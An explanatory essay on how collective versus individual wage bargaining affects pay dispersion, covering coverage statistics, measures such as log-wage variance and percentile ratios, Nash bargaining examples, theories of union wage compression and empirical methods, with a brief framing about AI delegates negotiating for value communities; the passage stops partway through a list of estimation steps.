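# Collective and Individual Wage Bargaining: Evidence on the Spread of Outcomes, and What It Implies for AI Delegates Bargaining over Values

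## How wages are set collectively or individually, and how spread is measured

Economists have studied whether bargaining alone or together affects the spread of outcomes mainly by looking at pay. In collective bargaining, one representative, usually a trade union, negotiates pay for a group of workers. In individual bargaining, each worker's pay depends on their own dealings with the employer. Spread means how far outcomes differ between people, and compression means a reduction in spread. In *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure*, Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer (2025) found, using data from Europe and North America, that pay is less unequal in countries where collective agreements cover more workers, but that the causes of this pattern remain uncertain.

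The same question arises for AI systems that can negotiate for people. A personal delegate is an AI system that bargains for one person, and a group delegate bargains for a whole group. Either can bargain over values as well as money. A value community is a set of people who share moral, religious or political aims that they want the world to reflect. Such a community could send one group delegate to deal with other communities, or each member could send a personal delegate. There are decades of data on wage bargaining, but not on this kind of bargaining.

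### Ways of setting pay

The simplest arrangement is the posted wage, where the employer decides what a job pays before meeting any applicant and then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. *Wage Posting or Wage Bargaining?* (Brenzel, Gartner and Schnabel, 2013) treats the employer's commitment to ignore counteroffers as crucial. An employer can make that commitment, for instance, by giving its managers no power to change the figure. The wage need not appear in the job advertisement, and it can vary with qualifications or experience as long as the employer sets the pay scale in advance.

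Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025), in *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*, count a firm as bargaining individually if it pays different amounts to workers in the same position whom it regards as equally productive. This definition includes haggling, but also differences in pay that arise without it. Suppose two equally qualified technicians apply to a firm that asks what they expect to earn. One names 3,500 euros a month, the other 3,800, and each gets an offer close to that figure. Their pay differs even though neither haggled. The wider definition is better for studying spread because a low first offer leaves a worker just as far behind as a failed negotiation does.

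Collective bargaining can cover a single firm or a whole sector. In firm-level bargaining, a union negotiates with one employer, sometimes for a single workplace. This is the American system, in which the contract sets actual wage rates and leaves little scope for paying more. In sectoral bargaining, unions and an employers' association settle terms for a whole industry, either nationally, as in Italy, or region by region, as is typical in Germany. Cazes, Garnero and colleagues (2019), in *Collective bargaining systems and workers' voice arrangements in OECD countries*, found that firm-level bargaining predominates in two-thirds of the countries in the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. Sectoral agreements play a significant role only in continental Europe.

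Many sectoral agreements set a wage floor, a minimum for each job or grade, and leave firms free to pay more through a local agreement, an individual negotiation or a decision of their own. The amount by which actual pay exceeds the floor is called the wage cushion, and it is substantial in several European countries. Under what lawyers call the favourability principle, a lower-level deal may improve on the sectoral terms but not undercut them. Jäger and colleagues report that this principle applies to at least some contracts in 23 of the 25 OECD countries with sectoral bargaining. The principle has exceptions, such as the opening clauses increasingly found in German agreements, which let a firm pay less than the floor under certain conditions, including economic difficulty.

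A worker can therefore be covered by a collective agreement and also bargain individually. Brenzel and colleagues used a 2011 survey that asked German establishments about their most recent hire. Employers negotiated pay with the applicant in 27% of hires where a collective agreement applied, compared with 38% of all hires.

The other 62% of hires in that survey took place at a posted wage. About 43% of those posted wages followed a collective agreement, so unions and employers had already bargained over them at a higher level. That leaves roughly 35% of all hires (62% times 57%) in which nobody bargained at any level. This matters for reading nearly all the research on unions, because workers without a collective agreement have often not negotiated at all.

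American surveys have found similar results. Hall and Krueger (2012), in *Evidence on the Incidence of Wage Posting, Wage Bargaining, and On-the-Job Search*, used 2008 interviews with 1,435 people who had taken their jobs within the previous ten years. About 37% reported any bargaining over pay, and the rest described a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Pew Research Center's *When negotiating starting salaries, most U.S. women and men don't ask for higher pay* reports that, in a 2023 survey, 32% of men and 28% of women had asked for more than the first offer when they were last hired.

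Caldwell and colleagues report a much higher figure, with 78% of workers at the German firms they surveyed holding positions in which individual bargaining is possible. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Caldwell and colleagues asked firms what their policies allowed, while Brenzel and colleagues asked what happened in one hire. A fixed offer that the employer had tailored to the applicant's stated expectations would count as bargaining for Caldwell and colleagues and probably as posting in the 2011 survey. Hall and Krueger also argue on theoretical grounds that if both sides know each other's alternatives, the employer may open with an offer that already reflects what the worker could have held out for, and the worker accepts it. Counts of visible haggling would then understate how common individual bargaining is.

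Cazes and colleagues call individual bargaining "not a realistic alternative" to collective bargaining, which is a stronger claim than any of this evidence supports. They argue that only a few employees can negotiate effectively, so a country without working collective bargaining must choose between no negotiation and state regulation. The German evidence suggests that firms are more willing to negotiate than this implies, although a firm's willingness to move a little on pay does not give a worker much leverage. Still, when researchers compare workers with and without a collective agreement, the group without one includes both people who bargained and people who took the posted wage. If posted wages are fairly uniform within a firm, the contrast between collective and purely individual bargaining could be larger than such a comparison shows.

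### Coverage, extension and exemption

Coverage is the share of workers whose pay is at least partly set by a collective agreement, whether or not they belong to a union. In some countries it differs greatly from union membership. Jäger and colleagues put French union membership at 10.8% in 2016 and French coverage at 99.9% in 2018. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining coverage rates in Member States with a national minimum wage* gives French coverage as 98.0% for 2024. In the United States, coverage and membership are nearly equal. Coverage was about 12% in 2018, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that unions represented 11.2% of wage and salary workers in 2025, while 10.0% were members.

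Across the OECD, union membership halved from 30% of employees in 1985 to 15% in 2023/24, and collective bargaining coverage fell from 47% to 33.6%, according to the OECD's *Membership of unions and employers' organisations, and bargaining coverage* (2025). Jäger and colleagues report average coverage of 62%, but their sample is mainly European and counts Malta as much as Germany. The OECD weights countries by their number of employees, so the United States strongly influences its average.

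Collective agreements can cover more workers than unions have as members. In most countries, an employer that belongs to the signing association must apply the agreement to all its workers, whether or not they are in the union. Governments can also apply a sectoral agreement to employers that never signed it or joined the association, which is called legal extension. About two-thirds of OECD countries allow this in some form. Extension is automatic or close to it in France, Iceland, Italy and Spain, while in Germany a labour ministry must decide on it. The United States has no general equivalent. Unions there must win majority support in each workplace, often against the employer's resistance, and the resulting contract covers only that workplace.

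Coverage measures how far collective agreements reach, but not how much they change pay. The OECD counts expired agreements if their terms still hold in law, and it warns that near-universal coverage can coexist with weak bargaining power. Agreements are also not always enforced. Jäger and colleagues cite Italian research that found many workers earning less than the wage floor that applied to them.

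Collective agreements also leave some workers out, most often those at the top. American labour law does not protect managers and supervisors who want to bargain collectively, and German agreements typically exempt managers and higher-level staff even in firms that have signed. Pay varies less in a group without managers even before a union negotiates, so a researcher who compares it with a group that includes them will overestimate how much the union compresses pay. Some low-paid workers are also left out, since the American statute has historically excluded farm and domestic workers, and outsourcing can move low-paid staff outside an agreement's coverage.

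### Measures of spread

Economists usually measure pay gaps in proportions, so they take the natural logarithm of each wage. A worker on 20 an hour earns twice as much as one on 10, and a worker on 80 earns twice as much as one on 40. In money the gaps are 10 and 40, but in logs both are 0.69. When a gap is small, the log difference is close to the percentage difference, so 0.05 means about 5%. If everyone gets the same percentage rise, the spread of log wages does not change.

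The variance of log wages condenses all these gaps into one number. For n workers with wages w, and with m as the average of their log wages, it is

Var(ln w) = (1/n) × Σ (ln w − m)²

Squaring gives extra weight to workers far from the average, whether they are very poorly or very highly paid.

Percentile ratios compare wages at two points in the distribution. Nine in ten workers earn no more than the 90th percentile wage. The 90/50 ratio divides that wage by the median, so it describes the upper half of the distribution. The 50/10 ratio divides the median by the 10th percentile wage and describes the lower half. The Gini coefficient is the average wage gap between all pairs of workers, divided by twice the mean wage. It is 0 if everyone earns the same and approaches 1 if one person earns everything.

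Suppose eleven workers earn hourly wages of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, 26, 30, 40 and 60. With eleven wages, the 10th percentile is the second-lowest (12), the median is the sixth (20) and the 90th percentile is the second-highest (40). The 90/50 ratio is 40/20 = 2.0 and the 50/10 ratio is 20/12 = 1.67. Now suppose a collective agreement sets a floor of 16, which raises the three lowest wages to 16 and changes nothing else.

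| Measure | Original pay | With a floor of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 90/50 ratio | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 50/10 ratio | 1.67 | 1.25 |
| Variance of log wages | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The floor compresses the lower half and leaves the 90/50 ratio unchanged. Percentile ratios also miss changes beyond the percentiles they use. If the best-paid worker went from 60 to 600, neither ratio would move, while the Gini coefficient of the original list would rise from 0.29 to about 0.7. Two studies of the same reform can therefore reach different conclusions about inequality without either being wrong. None of these measures counts people without a wage. If the employer responded to the new floor by dismissing the three lowest-paid workers, pay among those who remained would still look more equal than before.

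### Spread within a group, between groups and across an economy

It also matters whose pay goes into the calculation. A union may narrow pay among the workers it bargains for while raising their average above that of everyone else. Spread within the covered group then falls, but a gap opens, or widens, between covered and uncovered workers. The effect on the whole economy depends on both, and on how many workers have coverage. With s as the covered share, the variance of log wages splits exactly into

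total variance = s × (variance among covered) + (1 − s) × (variance among uncovered) + s(1 − s) × (gap in average log pay)²

Suppose the variance of log wages is 0.15 among covered workers and 0.30 among uncovered ones, and that average log wages are 0.15 higher for covered workers. At 12% coverage, near the American level, the total variance is 0.28. At 50% it is 0.23, and at 98%, as in France, it is 0.15. The variances and the wage gap are invented, but the example shows how a union can halve the variance among its own workers and barely change national inequality when few workers are covered. The calculation assumes that agreements don't affect the pay of workers outside them. If such effects, called spillovers, are large, the total can be quite different.

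The level of bargaining limits which pay gaps an agreement can close. A firm-level agreement can narrow gaps inside one firm. Denk, Garnero and colleagues (2019) point out in *The role of collective bargaining systems for labour market performance* that sectoral bargaining can also narrow gaps between firms in the same industry, and national bargaining can narrow gaps between industries. A country with many firm-level agreements could have very even pay inside each firm and still be highly unequal, because some firms pay much more than others.

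Wage compression can also happen with or without a pay cut for the best paid. Suppose the 90/50 ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.6. The median could have risen from 20 to 25 while the 90th percentile stayed at 40, in which case high earners lost only relative to the median. Or the median could have stayed at 20 while the 90th percentile dropped from 40 to 32, which is an absolute loss.

To establish an absolute loss, though, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have earned without the collective agreement, and last year's pay is a poor guide to that. If a union wins an engineer a 2% rise when she could have got 6% alone, she has lost by bargaining collectively, even though her pay went up.

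## Why bargaining as a group could narrow pay

A union can change both the total an employer pays its workers and how the workers share it. A simple model of bargaining helps separate these two effects.

### The Nash bargaining wage

Economists often model pay negotiations with a formula that goes back to the mathematician John Nash. It starts from each side's outside option, meaning what that side gets if the talks fail. A worker's outside option might be a job elsewhere or unemployment benefit. If the worker produces more in this job than the outside option is worth, both sides can gain from a deal, and the wage determines how they split the gain. If the employer would earn nothing from the job without a deal, the Nash wage is

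wage = outside option + bargaining power × (product − outside option)

The worker's bargaining power, b, is a number from 0 to 1. At 0 the employer pays just enough to keep the worker, and at 1 the worker receives everything they produce. It reflects patience, negotiating skill, willingness to risk a breakdown and anything else that affects the split, apart from the outside options. The formula comes from choosing the wage that maximises (wage − outside option)^b × (product − wage)^(1−b).

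Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each produce 100. Their outside options are 40, 50 and 70, and their bargaining powers are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If each bargains alone, Ana gets 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 52, Ben gets 70 and Carla gets 88, so the employer pays 210 in total. Their pay differs only because some of them have better alternatives and bargain harder.

Now a union bargains for all three with a power of 0.5. Together they produce 300 and their outside options add up to 160, so the union wins 160 + 0.5 × 140 = 230. It must then choose a sharing rule, which determines how the three divide the 230.

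| Arrangement | Ana | Ben | Carla | Carla's pay ÷ Ana's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bargains alone | 52 | 70 | 88 | 1.69 |
| Union, uniform rate | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 1.00 |
| Union, equal split of the gain over outside options | 63.3 | 73.3 | 93.3 | 1.47 |
| Union, same percentage rise for all | 57.0 | 76.7 | 96.4 | 1.69 |
| Each bargains alone, but with a power of 0.5 | 70 | 75 | 85 | 1.21 |

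With a uniform rate, Ana gains 24.7 and Carla loses 11.3. With an equal split of the gain, each worker gets their outside option plus 23.3. All three are then better off than when they bargained alone, and the gap between Carla and Ana narrows only from 36 to 30. If everyone gets the same percentage rise, the ratio of Carla's pay to Ana's stays at 1.69. The union and the total are the same in all three cases, so most of the compression comes from the sharing rule rather than from the workers uniting.

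The last row of the table limits this argument. If each worker bargained alone but had a power of 0.5, the employer would again pay 230, and pay would be more even than under the equal split. Part of the original spread arose because Carla negotiated better than Ana, and anything that equalises negotiating strength removes that part, whether a union or an equally skilled personal delegate for each worker. Vogel (2008), in *Union Wage Compression in a Right-to-Manage Model*, also derived compression from the bargaining itself. In a right-to-manage model, the union and the employer negotiate wages, and the employer then decides how many people to hire. Vogel found that unions in this model mainly raise the pay of low-skilled workers.

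The example also assumes that the union bargains better than the workers do on average. If the union's bargaining power were about 0.36, the total would stay at 210, and any sharing rule could only move money from one worker to another. A uniform rate would then be 70, which would take 18 from Carla and give it to Ana. Even the equal split would pay Ben 66.7 and Carla 86.7, slightly less than each earned alone.

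A union can probably do better than that, because an employer can usually manage without one worker for a while, but a strike by everyone may stop production. Jäger and colleagues explain that strikes change what each side gets while there is no agreement, which is crucial in determining pay in standard bargaining models. They cite evidence that unions may win higher wages where the law limits employers' ability to permanently replace strikers.

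### Why a union would choose a compressing rule

A union that cared only about its members' average pay and the number of jobs would have no reason to prefer the uniform rate, because the average is 76.7 under all three sharing rules. Economists have often assumed that unions have only these two aims, but Jäger and colleagues point out that this assumption makes the observed pattern of union pay hard to explain. Something else must lead unions towards equal pay, and there are at least five possible explanations.

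#### The median voter

Suppose union members vote on pay and each prefers a certain degree of equality. The median member's preferred policy will beat any alternative, because that member and everyone on one side of them form a majority. Union leaders who want to stay in office will therefore pursue that policy.

The median member gains from equal pay if they earn less than the mean. In the earlier list of eleven wages from 10 to 60, the median is 20 and the mean is 24.4, so sharing the same wage bill equally would give the median worker a 22% rise. Pay is usually skewed like this, with a few high earners pulling up the mean. Without this skew, the median member would not gain from equal pay. For example, Ben earns exactly the mean when the three workers bargain alone, so he gets 76.7 from either the uniform rate or the equal percentage rise.

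The median voter can also favour wider gaps. *Bargaining Unit Composition and the Returns to Education and Tenure* (Babcock and Engberg, 1999) studied union contracts for Pennsylvania teachers between 1983 and 1989. The longer the median teacher in a district had served, the larger the pay gap between long-serving and newer teachers. The relationship was very strong where the local community supported union activity, and weak or absent where it did not. This is good evidence for the theory, because a general preference for equality would not make unions widen the gap in districts with more experienced staff. Contracts that pay new recruits on a lower scale also fit the theory, since people who have not yet joined cannot vote. A cap on individual salaries, as in American professional basketball, fits too if most players earn too little to be affected.

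Kaufman (2002), in *Models of Union Wage Determination*, reviewed half a century of theory about what unions try to achieve. He found that most empirical studies of union pay structures made little use of formal models, and that those that did nearly always used the median voter model. That model makes the restrictive assumptions that members vote on a single issue, elections are perfectly democratic, and members can control their leaders without effort or expense. Its simplest version also has an implausible consequence. If employers lay off the newest workers first, the median member can vote for a wage so high that everyone with less seniority loses their job. The next median member can then do the same, until the union no longer exists. Kaufman notes that strike costs and limits on what employers can afford slow or stop this process.

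#### The standard rate

Many unions demand a standard rate, which is one wage for a given job, whoever does it and whichever firm employs them. They usually justify it as a way to stop firms from competing by paying lower wages. If one foundry pays its moulders 15 while another pays 20, the first can undercut the second on price, and the second will press its workers to accept less. A standard rate removes that threat and so protects even the workers who could have got slightly more by bargaining alone.

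A standard rate compresses pay among people who do the same job, both within a firm and between firms. It does not by itself bring a labourer's pay closer to an electrician's. Unions may do that by asking for the same rise in money for everyone. A rise of 2 an hour takes a labourer from 10 to 12 and an electrician from 40 to 42, which cuts the ratio between them from 4 to 3.5. Kaufman reports that some researchers attribute such flat rises to skilled workers having little voting power, because they are typically a small share of the members.

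#### Limits on managers' discretion

Unions may also insist on fixed rates because they do not trust managers to decide who deserves more. Kaufman reports that unions typically prefer pay rises based on seniority rather than merit, and have often preferred hourly wages to payment by output. These rules stop supervisors from using pay to reward favourites or punish troublemakers. They reduce pay differences between workers with the same job and experience, but may preserve large differences between new and long-serving staff.

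The US Supreme Court gave a related argument in *J.I. Case Co. v. NLRB* (1944). A manufacturer in Illinois had signed individual one-year contracts with about three-quarters of its employees, and it refused to bargain with a newly elected union over anything those contracts covered. The Court ruled that the contracts did not limit the company's duty to bargain. To the objection that some workers might have got better terms alone, Justice Robert Jackson replied that employers often grant an individual advantage by weakening some other standard that protects the group, and that such advantages always raise the suspicion that they will come at the group's expense in the long run. This gives a union a reason to oppose special deals even when they take nothing from the other workers at the time.

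#### Insurance against bad luck

None of these three explanations easily accounts for why Carla would join the union, since she loses from the uniform rate. Agell and Lommerud (1992) found it troublesome that standard theories do not explain why highly productive workers join a redistributive union. They suggested that workers may agree to equal pay before they know how well they will do. Workers cannot buy private insurance against a disappointing career, and a compressed pay scale partly substitutes for it.

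Agell (2002) set this out in a simple model in *On the Determinants of Labour Market Institutions*. Half of all workers will turn out to suit good jobs and half to suit bad jobs, but people know only their own chances beforehand. Suppose the market pays 140 in good jobs and 60 in bad ones, and that workers value money logarithmically, so that each doubling of pay is worth the same to them. A worker with an even chance of either job would accept a guaranteed wage as low as about 92 instead of the gamble, which pays 100 on average. If compressing pay eliminated no jobs, this worker would vote for complete equality.

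More talented workers want less insurance because they expect to pay for it. Under the same assumptions, someone with a 60% chance of a good job would prefer wages of 120 and 80, and someone with a 70% chance would keep the market wages of 140 and 60. But if market wages widened to 160 and 40, the worker with the 70% chance would vote to bring them back to 140 and 60. More generally, Agell finds that support for compression grows as market pay becomes more unequal, even among people who expect to do well.

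Equal pay reduces employment in the model because employers hire fewer people for bad jobs when wages for those jobs rise. The union therefore stops short of complete equality. It compresses pay more if unemployment benefits are generous, since losing a job then hurts less, and less if employers cut many jobs in response to a higher wage. It also compresses pay less if taxes already even out incomes, because workers then have less need for a union to do it. For the average worker in this model, a redistributive union is better than an unregulated market, but a redistributive government is better still because it avoids the unemployment caused by compressing pay.

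Insurance is also the only one of the five explanations that gives members a reason to join a union that wins no extra money from the employer. Burda's *Unions and Wage Insurance* reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which covered workers need not earn more on average than in a free market.

The evidence for insurance as a motive is mostly indirect. Agell cites historical research on Massachusetts, where average unemployment appears to have exceeded 15% in the depressions of the 1870s and 1890s. Unions there paid benefits to unemployed members, lent them money to travel to new jobs, and pressed employers to shorten everyone's hours instead of dismissing people. These policies show that members wanted protection from risk, but the policies did not compress wages. Agell also compared up to 25 rich countries. Those that traded more had more centralised bargaining and more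 equal disposable incomes, which he connects with the risks of an open economy. He warns against treating these correlations as causal, and his caution is justified because the sample is so small.

Agell also acknowledges a weakness in this explanation. Once people learn that they suit a good job, they no longer need the insurance and have a reason to leave the arrangement. Someone who sensibly votes for a flat pay scale at 25 may therefore regret it at 40.

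#### Egalitarian conviction

Members may believe that large pay differences are unfair, or care about workers who earn less than they do. In *On Relative Pay and Union Egalitarianism*, Kiander and Niemeläinen modelled this by including another group's wage in each union's objective. Pay differed less in their model when the groups cooperated than when their unions acted as rivals. Complete equality was inefficient, because a different set of wages would have made at least one group better off and neither worse off, but partial equalisation could be good for employment.

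Stennek (2020), in *Why Unions Reduce Wage Inequality*, observes that unions mainly raise the lowest wages, which seems to go well beyond the immediate self-interest of the median member. The Swedish Trade Union Confederation says its motive is fairness, but also partly strategy. It expects a "domino effect": when the lowest wages rise, employers raise the next wages up to restore the pay differences they use to motivate staff.

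Suppose a firm pays cleaners 14 and technicians 20, and wants technicians to earn at least 25% more than cleaners so that people will train for the job. If the union pushes cleaners' pay to 17, the firm will raise technicians' pay to 21.25 without any negotiation. Both groups gain, and the pay ratio falls from 1.43 to 1.25. If the union had bargained for the technicians instead, it would have used some of its power to win a premium that the employer was willing to pay anyway. Stennek argues that the median worker may gain more from this strategy than from a direct claim. Swedish employers also appear to believe in the effect, since resisting increases in the lowest wages comes first on their list of five main priorities in wage negotiations. These domino effects also undo some of the compression, so a union that relied heavily on them would raise everyone's pay but not narrow the spread much.

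#### How the predictions differ

Most of these motives would narrow pay in a factory with many low-paid workers and a few highly paid ones, so evidence from such factories can hardly distinguish between them. A hospital union with 60 nurses and 40 cleaners would be a better test. The median member is a nurse, so a union that followed the median voter would put nurses first and might widen the gap between nurses and cleaners. A standard rate would give all nurses one wage and all cleaners another, but could leave the gap between the two jobs unchanged. Limits on managers' discretion would have much the same effect, except that pay could rise with seniority in both jobs.

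A desire for insurance would do little to raise the cleaners' pay, because a qualified nurse runs almost no risk of becoming a cleaner. It might still lead nurses to support equal pay between wards or hospitals if they could not be sure where they would end up. A union with egalitarian convictions would raise the cleaners' pay even at the nurses' expense. A union that counted on domino effects would also start with the cleaners, but would expect the nurses' pay to follow.

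The Pennsylvania teachers behaved as the median-voter theory predicts, but unions' tendency to raise the lowest wages fits explanations based on conviction or strategy better. Both kinds of explanation can be true, since unions differ in how democratic they are and in what their members believe.

### The limit set by exit

A union can hold down the pay of its strongest members only as long as they stay. Carla would have good reason to leave the union if she could still negotiate with the same employer, because she would get 88 instead of 76.7. American law rules this out because a union that wins a majority represents everyone in the workplace. Jackson wrote that individual advantages will generally "go in as a contribution to the collective result". Carla may vote against the union, but if she loses the vote, her only alternative is to quit. She stays because her outside option is 70, which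 is less than the 76.7 she gets through the union.

If another firm then offers Carla 80, the outside options add up to 170 and the union wins 235. The uniform rate rises to 78.3, but that is still less than 80, so she leaves. Ana and Ben now produce 200 between them, and with an unchanged power of 0.5 the union wins 145, or 72.5 each, which is 4.2 less than the 76.7 they each had before. The union may also be weaker without Carla. If its power fell below about 0.45, an equal share would give Ben less than 70, and he too would do better alone.

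Ana and Ben can avoid this by giving up complete equality. If the union pays Carla 80, or slightly more, it has 155 left for the other two, which is 77.5 each. If her outside option rises to 90, the union must pay her 90 and can give the others only 75. So the better Carla's alternatives, the less the union can compress pay, even if Ana and Ben always outvote her.

A wage floor is another solution. Jackson noted that a collective agreement may set only minimum rates and leave the rest to individual bargaining, and many European agreements do so. Suppose Carla's outside option is the original 70 and the employer will still spend 230 in total. If she negotiates her usual 88, the remaining 142 is enough to pay Ana and Ben a floor of 71 each. Ana then gains 19, Ben gains 1 and Carla loses nothing. Pay is less equal than under the uniform rate, but nobody has a reason to leave.

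In *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante (2001) used the exit argument to explain why unions declined in the United States and Britain while pay became more unequal. In their model, an old industry employs skilled and unskilled workers, and a new industry can use only skilled ones. Competition leaves firms in the old industry with no profit, so a union there can only redistribute pay between workers. Unskilled workers are the majority and vote to take as much as they can from the skilled. They can take only so much, because skilled workers will leave if they earn less than the new industry would pay them minus the cost of moving there.

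Suppose 40% of workers in the old industry are skilled. Each skilled worker produces 100, each unskilled worker produces 60, and moving to the new industry costs 30. Technical change then raises what a skilled worker can produce, and therefore earn, in the new industry.

| Skilled pay in the new industry | Less the cost of moving | Union pay, skilled | Union pay, unskilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 80 | 80 | 73.3 |
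| 120 | 90 | 90 | 66.7 |
| 130 | 100 | 100 | 60 |

In the top row, the union takes 20 from each skilled worker and shares it among the unskilled. In the bottom row, it can take nothing, so everyone earns what they produce, as they would without a union. If pay in the new industry rises further, the skilled workers leave. Unskilled workers' pay has fallen from 73.3 to 60, even though they are no less productive. In this account, technical change is the original cause of the wider pay gap, and the end of the union widens it further.

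Acemoglu and colleagues also considered unions that encourage training as well as redistributing pay. A firm gains from training a worker only if the worker's output rises by more than their pay, and compressing pay can make this happen. If training raises output from 60 to 100 but a compressed scale raises pay by only 20, the firm keeps the other 20 and has a reason to offer the training. Without compression, pay would rise by the full 40 and the firm would have no reason to offer it. Skilled workers ignore this benefit to others when they decide whether to leave the union, so they leave too soon for the good of the economy as a whole.

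American private-sector union membership fell from 24% in 1980 to 12% in 1990, while pay inequality among men rose sharply. But inequality had started to rise in the early 1970s, before the overall membership rate began to fall, which suggests that union decline did not cause the initial rise. Until the late 1980s, membership also fell much faster among young workers than among older ones, as one would expect if young people were choosing college and non-union jobs from the start. Dinlersoz and Greenwood later found in a statistical analysis that technical change favouring skilled workers was an important factor in American union decline.

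Some groups of skilled workers have also rebelled against flat pay scales. Acemoglu and colleagues recall that New York subway drivers once temporarily left their union, formed their own and struck for wider pay differences. Skilled trades in the American car workers' union also tried to break away, and in 1983 Sweden's metalworkers' union and the engineering employers left national wage bargaining.

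Technical change is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that hostile governments, employer resistance and stronger competition between firms may also have weakened unions. Many continental European countries adopted similar technology without a comparable fall in coverage. This may be partly because workers there who change firms often remain under a collective agreement, which usually lets the new employer pay more than the floor. The model also assumes that unions win nothing from employers, which makes exit more likely than it would otherwise be. When the union won 230 and split the gain over outside options equally, Carla earned 93.3, more than she could get alone. A union that increases the total can use the increase to make pay more equal or to keep its strongest members.

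### How unions can widen the spread

The pay gap between union members and similar workers elsewhere works against the narrowing of pay among members. Kaufman puts this gap at about 15% on average in the United States and Canada, and typically at 7% to 15% in Britain and Australia. In the earlier example with 12% coverage, the 0.15 gap in average log pay added only about 0.002 to the national variance of log wages, while the lower variance among covered workers reduced it by 0.018. If the union had won its members the same rise without narrowing the spread of their pay, national inequality would have increased slightly.

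A union's effect on national pay inequality depends partly on whether its members already earned more or less than other workers. Suppose the union raises members' average log pay by 0.15. If they already earned 0.20 more than others, the gap would widen and the national variance of log pay would rise by about 0.009. If they had earned 0.20 less, the gap would narrow and the variance would fall by about 0.004. A pilots' union and a cleaners' union could therefore have opposite effects on inequality even if they followed identical pay policies.

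Unions may also reduce the pay of people they do not represent. If a higher wage leads an employer to hire fewer people, those who miss out must look for work elsewhere, and competition from them can hold down wages there. Studies that Kaufman reviews found that employment grew 2% to 4% a year more slowly in unionised firms in the United States, Canada and Australia, although the evidence on whether unions reduce the level of employment conflicts. In insider-outsider models, the union gives little or no weight to people without a job in the firm, so it readily accepts this harm to them. But unions can also raise pay at other firms, since employers without a union may pay more to keep one out.

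Unions widen some pay differences even among their own members. They generally increase the extra pay for dangerous or unpleasant work, and Kaufman found that they narrowed pay gaps between sexes and between races in some cases and widened them in others. Economists therefore had to measure the net effect, as Richard Freeman did for American workers in 1980.

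## Comparisons of covered and uncovered workers

Freeman (1980), in *Unionism and the Dispersion of Wages*, compared American men in private-sector jobs with and without a union contract. Earlier research had concentrated on the difference in average pay between union members and other workers, but Freeman also looked at how much pay varied within each group. Pay varied less among union workers because contracts standardised rates within and across workplaces. Unions also narrowed the pay gap between manual and office staff at the same employer. Together, these effects outweighed the gap between union and non-union workers, so unions seemed to reduce wage inequality overall.

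Union workers may have been more alike than other workers before a union arrived, which weakens any such comparison. A car plant employs many people with similar training to do similar jobs, and their pay would probably vary little even without a union contract. Researchers can adjust for education and age, but surveys do not record everything that affects pay.

### Who gets a union job

Unmeasured differences between workers matter most when researchers estimate which workers gain from unions. In *The Effect of Unions on the Distribution of Wages*, Card (1992) found that in simple comparisons the union wage gap ranged from over 30% for low-wage workers to 10% for high-wage workers. Card noted in *The Effect of Unions on Wage Inequality in the U.S. Labor Market* (2001) that the gap can be negative for highly skilled men. Taken at face value, these gaps imply that unions greatly narrow the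 spread of pay.

Workers who get union jobs are not typical of their skill group. Suppose people without a degree earn 15 an hour on average outside the union, and a union job pays 18. Many people apply, so the employer can pick those who would have earned 16.5 elsewhere. Comparing 18 with the average of 15 suggests a gain of 20%, but the people hired gained only about 9%.

Among highly skilled workers, the bias instead makes the gain look too small. Suppose they earn 40 on average elsewhere and the union job also pays 40. The best of them have better offers, so the job attracts people who would have earned 38. The gain appears to be zero but is actually about 5%. A simple comparison would therefore suggest that low-skilled workers gain 20 percentage points more than highly skilled ones, when the real difference is about 4 points.

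Card (1996), in *The Effect of Unions on the Structure of Wages*, followed the same American workers over time, analysing five skill groups separately. A person's ability changes little in a year, so it cannot explain much of a pay rise that comes with moving into a union job.

However, some workers misreport whether they have union coverage, and following people over time makes this problem worse. Suppose 30 workers in 1,000 really join or leave a union in a given year, while reporting errors create another 40 apparent changes. Pay does not change in those 40 cases, so a true union effect of 20% would look like about 9%. Card's method corrected for these errors as well as for hidden ability.

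The corrected estimates in *The Effect of Unions on the Structure of Wages* still showed larger gains for less skilled workers. They also confirmed both kinds of selection, since union members with few recorded skills were better workers than their records suggested, and those with many were worse. Simple comparisons therefore overstated how much unions compressed wages, though some of the compression was real. Card described the remaining effect on the variance of wages in the late 1980s as relatively modest.

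Even a modest effect of unions on wage inequality can matter when union membership changes. Between 1973–74 and 1993, the share of American men in unions fell, most sharply among the less skilled. Card attributed 15–20% of the rise in male wage inequality to this change, but very little of the rise among women to changes in their membership. Low-wage women had also left unions, but better-paid women had joined them.

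### Reweighting

The variance shows how much unions compress pay, but not where in the distribution. In *Labor Market Institutions and the Distribution of Wages, 1973-1992*, DiNardo, Fortin and Lemieux (1996) proposed a method for estimating the whole wage distribution under a different level of coverage.

Suppose half of covered workers are over 40, but only a quarter of uncovered workers are. The researcher counts each uncovered worker over 40 twice (0.50/0.25) and each younger one as two-thirds of a worker (0.50/0.75). The uncovered group then has the same age mix as the covered group, and the researcher can use its wages to estimate what covered workers would have earned without an agreement. Combining this reweighted group with the uncovered workers at their original weights gives a wage distribution for an economy with no coverage. Reweighting covered workers to resemble uncovered ones,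 then adding the covered workers at their original weights, gives the distribution with full coverage.

Reweighting keeps the pay differences between people of the same age, which a comparison of averages would lose. Percentile ratios, the variance and the Gini coefficient all follow directly from the reweighted distribution. Unlike Card's method, reweighting doesn't correct for differences in ability that the data don't record. It assumes that covered and uncovered workers with the same recorded characteristics would have had the same distribution of wages under the same arrangement.

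### Estimating β and κ

Jäger and colleagues used both reweighting and a simpler two-equation model in a paper first issued in December 2024 and reissued in November 2025. The paper's abstract mentions 18 economies, but its results table lists 26 countries (the United States, Canada and 24 in Europe). Most of the data come from 2018. The sample includes full-time private-sector employees aged 20 to 59, but excludes managers and industries that the public sector dominates, such as education and health care. Collective bargaining covers 9% of the American workers in this sample, a lower share than in the whole American workforce.

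One of the two equations describes who has coverage. The other describes what coverage does to pay, and Jäger and colleagues estimated it in three steps:

1. Among uncovered workers, they related log wages to gender, education and years of potential work experience.
2. They used this relationship to predict what every worker would earn without coverage, including those who had it.
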